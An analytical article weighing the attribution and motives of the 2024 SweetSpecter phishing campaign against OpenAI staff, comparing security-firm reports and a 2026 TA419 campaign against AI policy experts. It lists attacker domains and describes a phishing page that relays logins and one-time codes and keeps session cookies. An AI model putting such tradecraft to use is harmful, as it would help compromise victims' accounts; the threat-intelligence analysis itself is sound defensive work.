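In the same report, OpenAI used almost the same sentence about CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group, but in that case it also linked to an American government advisory. For SweetSpecter, it linked only to reports by security firms, none of which places the SugarGh0st operators in China. OpenAI may have had private evidence, such as login times or phone numbers, but outsiders cannot assess it.

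The location of the control servers is also weak evidence of where the attackers were, because attackers can rent a server almost anywhere. Proofpoint found that all the SweetSpecter servers it had identified appeared to be on one network, AS142032.

The operators' working hours would be more useful evidence of where they are based. Unit 42's *Operation Diplomatic Specter* tracked when a group called TGR-STA-0043 typed commands on its victims' systems. Over several months, the activity matched a nine-to-five day in China's time zone, which several other Asian countries share. Nobody has published a similar analysis of the SugarGh0st operators.

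### The Chinese state

OpenAI, Proofpoint and Talos did not say outright that the group worked for the Chinese government. The main evidence that it did is its choice of targets. Talos noted in 2023 that an attack on Uzbekistan's foreign ministry fitted the scope of Chinese intelligence work abroad. None of the companies described the attackers stealing money or demanding a ransom, which also makes espionage more likely than ordinary crime. But a private contractor could have chosen the same targets, hoping to sell what it found.

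China has repeatedly denied conducting cyberespionage, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026), but such a general denial is weak evidence about any one case.

Unit 42 made the only high-confidence claim about the state's involvement, judging that a single actor ran TGR-STA-0043's campaign "on behalf of Chinese state-aligned interests". Besides the working hours, it cited Mandarin comments in the group's tools and servers that only Chinese state groups had used. Some of the attackers' hosting companies accepted payment only in yuan. If TGR-STA-0043 and SweetSpecter were the same group, this evidence would also apply to the e-mails to OpenAI.

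### The SweetSpecter backdoor

Proofpoint and Unit 42 both introduced the name SweetSpecter in May 2024, and they may well have thought of it separately. Proofpoint used UNK_SweetSpecter as the name of a group, while Unit 42 gave the name SweetSpecter to a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to a machine. Unit 42 chose the name because the backdoor resembled SugarGh0st. Proofpoint did not explain its choice, but "sweet specter" is an obvious play on "sugar ghost".

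OpenAI's report seems to have combined TGR-STA-0043 with the group that used SugarGh0st. Its paragraph on the group links to Talos, Proofpoint and Unit 42. It describes the earlier targets as "political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia", the exact words Unit 42 used for the targets of TGR-STA-0043. Talos's list of possible SugarGh0st targets covers the same regions but also includes Latvia. OpenAI's statement that the group emerged in 2023 fits SugarGh0st better, since Unit 42 had traced TGR-STA-0043 back to late 2022. OpenAI may have had reasons to treat them as one group, but it did not give any.

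There is a real technical connection between the two programs. Unit 42 found that the SweetSpecter backdoor and SugarGh0st:

- use the same ODBC section of the Windows registry
- read a second campaign label from a registry entry called GPINFO
- write the main campaign label as a year and a month, such as 2023.03

Both programs also borrow from Gh0st RAT, but this probably does not explain all the similarities, because Talos listed the search for particular ODBC entries among the features that set SugarGh0st apart from the original Gh0st RAT. The developers may therefore have shared code, or one person may have worked on both programs.

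That would still not mean that the same people carried out the attacks. Developers can supply several groups, and groups can pass tools to one another. The campaigns themselves look quite different:

| | SugarGh0st campaigns | TGR-STA-0043 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest reported activity | August 2023 | Late 2022 |
| Usual way in | E-mailed archives that the victim must open | Known flaws in Microsoft Exchange mail servers and other web servers |
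| Control domains | Subdomains of drive-google-com[.]tk and gommask[.]online | Mainly subdomains of microsoft-ns1[.]com |
| First bytes sent to the server | The same each time | Random in the SweetSpecter backdoor |

Unit 42's list shares no control domains or server addresses with Proofpoint's or Talos's. Both sets of attackers used domain names that imitated large technology companies, but many other attackers do too.

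Unit 42 did not connect the groups in September 2025 either, when it renamed TGR-STA-0043 Phantom Taurus after another year of observation. The new report does not mention OpenAI, AI companies, SugarGh0st or SneakyChef. It still lists the SweetSpecter backdoor among the group's tools, but the targets are governments and telecommunications organisations in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Unit 42 wrote that Phantom Taurus shares a pool of infrastructure with other Chinese groups, but that nobody had seen other groups use its particular servers.

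The published evidence therefore supports a link between the two programs but does not show that one group used both. Extending Unit 42's high confidence to the e-mails sent to OpenAI would be a mistake.

### SneakyChef

The evidence that SneakyChef and UNK_SweetSpecter are the same group is much stronger. Talos reported that most of SneakyChef's new samples contacted account.drive-google-com[.]tk, and Proofpoint listed that domain as one of UNK_SweetSpecter's. The two companies were almost certainly using different names for the same operators behind the earlier SugarGh0st attacks.

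The OpenAI e-mails used a different domain, account.gommask[.]online, which Proofpoint found had briefly shared an internet address with the older one. That alone is modest evidence of a link, because unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an address. But both domains also served SugarGh0st, and the files in the two sets of attacks had the same false timestamps, so a coincidence is unlikely. The operators also seem to have kept the old domain running, since Talos saw computers looking it up until mid-May 2024, around the time of the attack on OpenAI.

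Talos never plainly stated that SneakyChef had sent the OpenAI e-mails. It discussed the new domain under a heading about the "threat actor" continuing to use old and new domains, which suggests that it meant SneakyChef. But in the same post it also wrote that Proofpoint's findings showed a "wider adoption" of SugarGh0st, which could mean that other groups had started using the malware.

The two companies' accounts are also not fully independent, because Yahoo's security team worked with both. Even if SneakyChef and UNK_SweetSpecter are the same people, combining what the companies know does not identify them and still gives only medium confidence that they speak Chinese.

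### Why Proofpoint suspected an interest in AI secrets

Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, because they sent an e-mail about an AI tool to a very small number of AI experts, asked to reach "technical personnel" and showed an interest in particular software.

These reasons are good evidence that the attackers wanted access to OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what they would have done with it. Any sensible attacker would write to OpenAI employees about ChatGPT, whether the aim was to steal research, read customers' conversations or get into another company. Technical staff would be useful targets in each case because they tend to have more access to internal systems. The short list of recipients is even weaker evidence of the aim, since Proofpoint described all the SugarGh0st campaigns it had seen as extremely targeted.

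Still, Proofpoint's explanation is probably the most natural one. The attackers chose one of the world's leading AI companies, which differed from other possible targets mainly in its knowledge of how to build AI systems. Proofpoint also qualified its explanation with the word "likely".

### The Reuters report of 8 May 2024

Proofpoint added that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about American efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI. It suggested that if Chinese organisations lost access, hackers aligned with China might target people who had it.

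Proofpoint first saw the archive, the files made for this campaign and the control server on the day Reuters published its story. That is too soon for the story to have prompted the attack, because the operators would have had to read it, choose OpenAI, find the employees' addresses, prepare the decoy and send the e-mails within a day.

Talos's data make this even less plausible. The control domain dates from March 2024, and computers were looking it up in April, so the operators' preparations had begun weeks before the story appeared. The domain's age does not show when they chose OpenAI as a target, because they might have created it for some other purpose.

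Proofpoint noted that the attack coincided with the story but did not claim that the story had triggered it. Its broader argument does not depend on the timing, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a Chinese group would have had reason to seek American AI knowledge long before that May. Without the coincidence, though, the argument only concerns what such groups might want in general and gives no specific evidence about this one.

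### Other possible aims

The group may instead have wanted OpenAI's customers' conversations with ChatGPT. People type confidential material into it, including drafts, code and questions about their work. The group had spent months attacking foreign ministries and might have valued such conversations more than research on AI. An ordinary employee's computer would not necessarily have given access to them, but the passwords that SugarGh0st recorded might have helped.

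The attackers may instead have wanted a foothold. Someone controlling an OpenAI employee's e-mail account could write convincingly to other staff, business partners or officials who dealt with the company. This would fit the request to pass the questions on to technical colleagues.

The group also used ChatGPT, and it might have wanted to know how OpenAI detected and banned hackers. The only published evidence for this motive is that the group had accounts that OpenAI could ban.

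The operators' requests to ChatGPT suggest that they had several jobs at once. In the examples OpenAI published, they asked about a car manufacturer, government employees and programs for sending text messages, but not about how to build AI models. Targeting OpenAI may have been one job among many, perhaps for a customer whose reasons the operators did not know. But OpenAI published only a selection of the requests, so the absence of questions about AI research proves little.

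The best evidence of what attackers want is normally what they steal. Unit 42 could describe the aims of TGR-STA-0043 in some detail because it had watched the group search victims' mailboxes for subjects such as President Xi, the oil exporters' group OPEC and the Biden administration. Nobody has reported that SweetSpecter infected a computer at OpenAI, so there are no searches or stolen files to study. SugarGh0st doesn't indicate the motive either, because it is a general-purpose tool that copies whatever its operator chooses. Proofpoint's explanation of the motive is reasonable, but it is still a guess.

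### TA419 and the AI policy experts

More than two years later, Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) described another attempt to reach American AI specialists, this time by TA419, a group Proofpoint considers aligned with China. From 8 July 2026, TA419 wrote to AI policy experts, posing as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It asked them to join a made-up advisory committee or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls.

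In February the group had posed as a senior employee of Anthropic in an e-mail to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. According to *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026), the subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude".

Both groups sent tailored messages about AI to a handful of people and gave them a plausible reason to help a stranger. Proofpoint again counted fewer than ten targets in the 2026 campaign, according to KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*.

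The methods were otherwise very different. SweetSpecter attached its malware to the e-mail, whereas TA419's opening messages contained nothing harmful. Only people who replied received a link, which led to a fake page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. The page passed the victim's login details, including any one-time code, to Microsoft as they were typed, so the login succeeded. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers then kept the session cookies, small files that keep a user signed in. These let them into the victim's cloud account without infecting a computer, so the attack could have worked on a Mac or a phone as well.

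TA419 also had different targets, who worked at think tanks, universities and law firms. The headline of Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, mentions AI firms, but TA419 impersonated an Anthropic employee rather than attacking Anthropic itself. Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". In 2024, Proofpoint had suspected SweetSpecter of seeking information about the technology itself.

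KSL reported that Proofpoint attributed the TA419 campaign to a Chinese group based on its malware, servers and targets. Proofpoint had traced the group's activity back to at least April 2025 and given it a regular TA number, which it had not done for UNK_SweetSpecter in May 2024. But Otto noted that in its report, Proofpoint did not directly link TA419 to the Chinese government or say whether anyone's account had been compromised.

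None of the coverage of TA419 mentions SugarGh0st, SweetSpecter or a server that the two groups shared. Both groups used domains that imitated file-sharing services, but this is a common trick. A link between their servers would be hard to find because TA419 hides its servers' real addresses behind the delivery network of Cloudflare, an internet services company. Markovic quotes Proofpoint as saying that TA419 does this consistently. Proofpoint had connected SweetSpecter's old and new domains because it could see where the operators hosted them.
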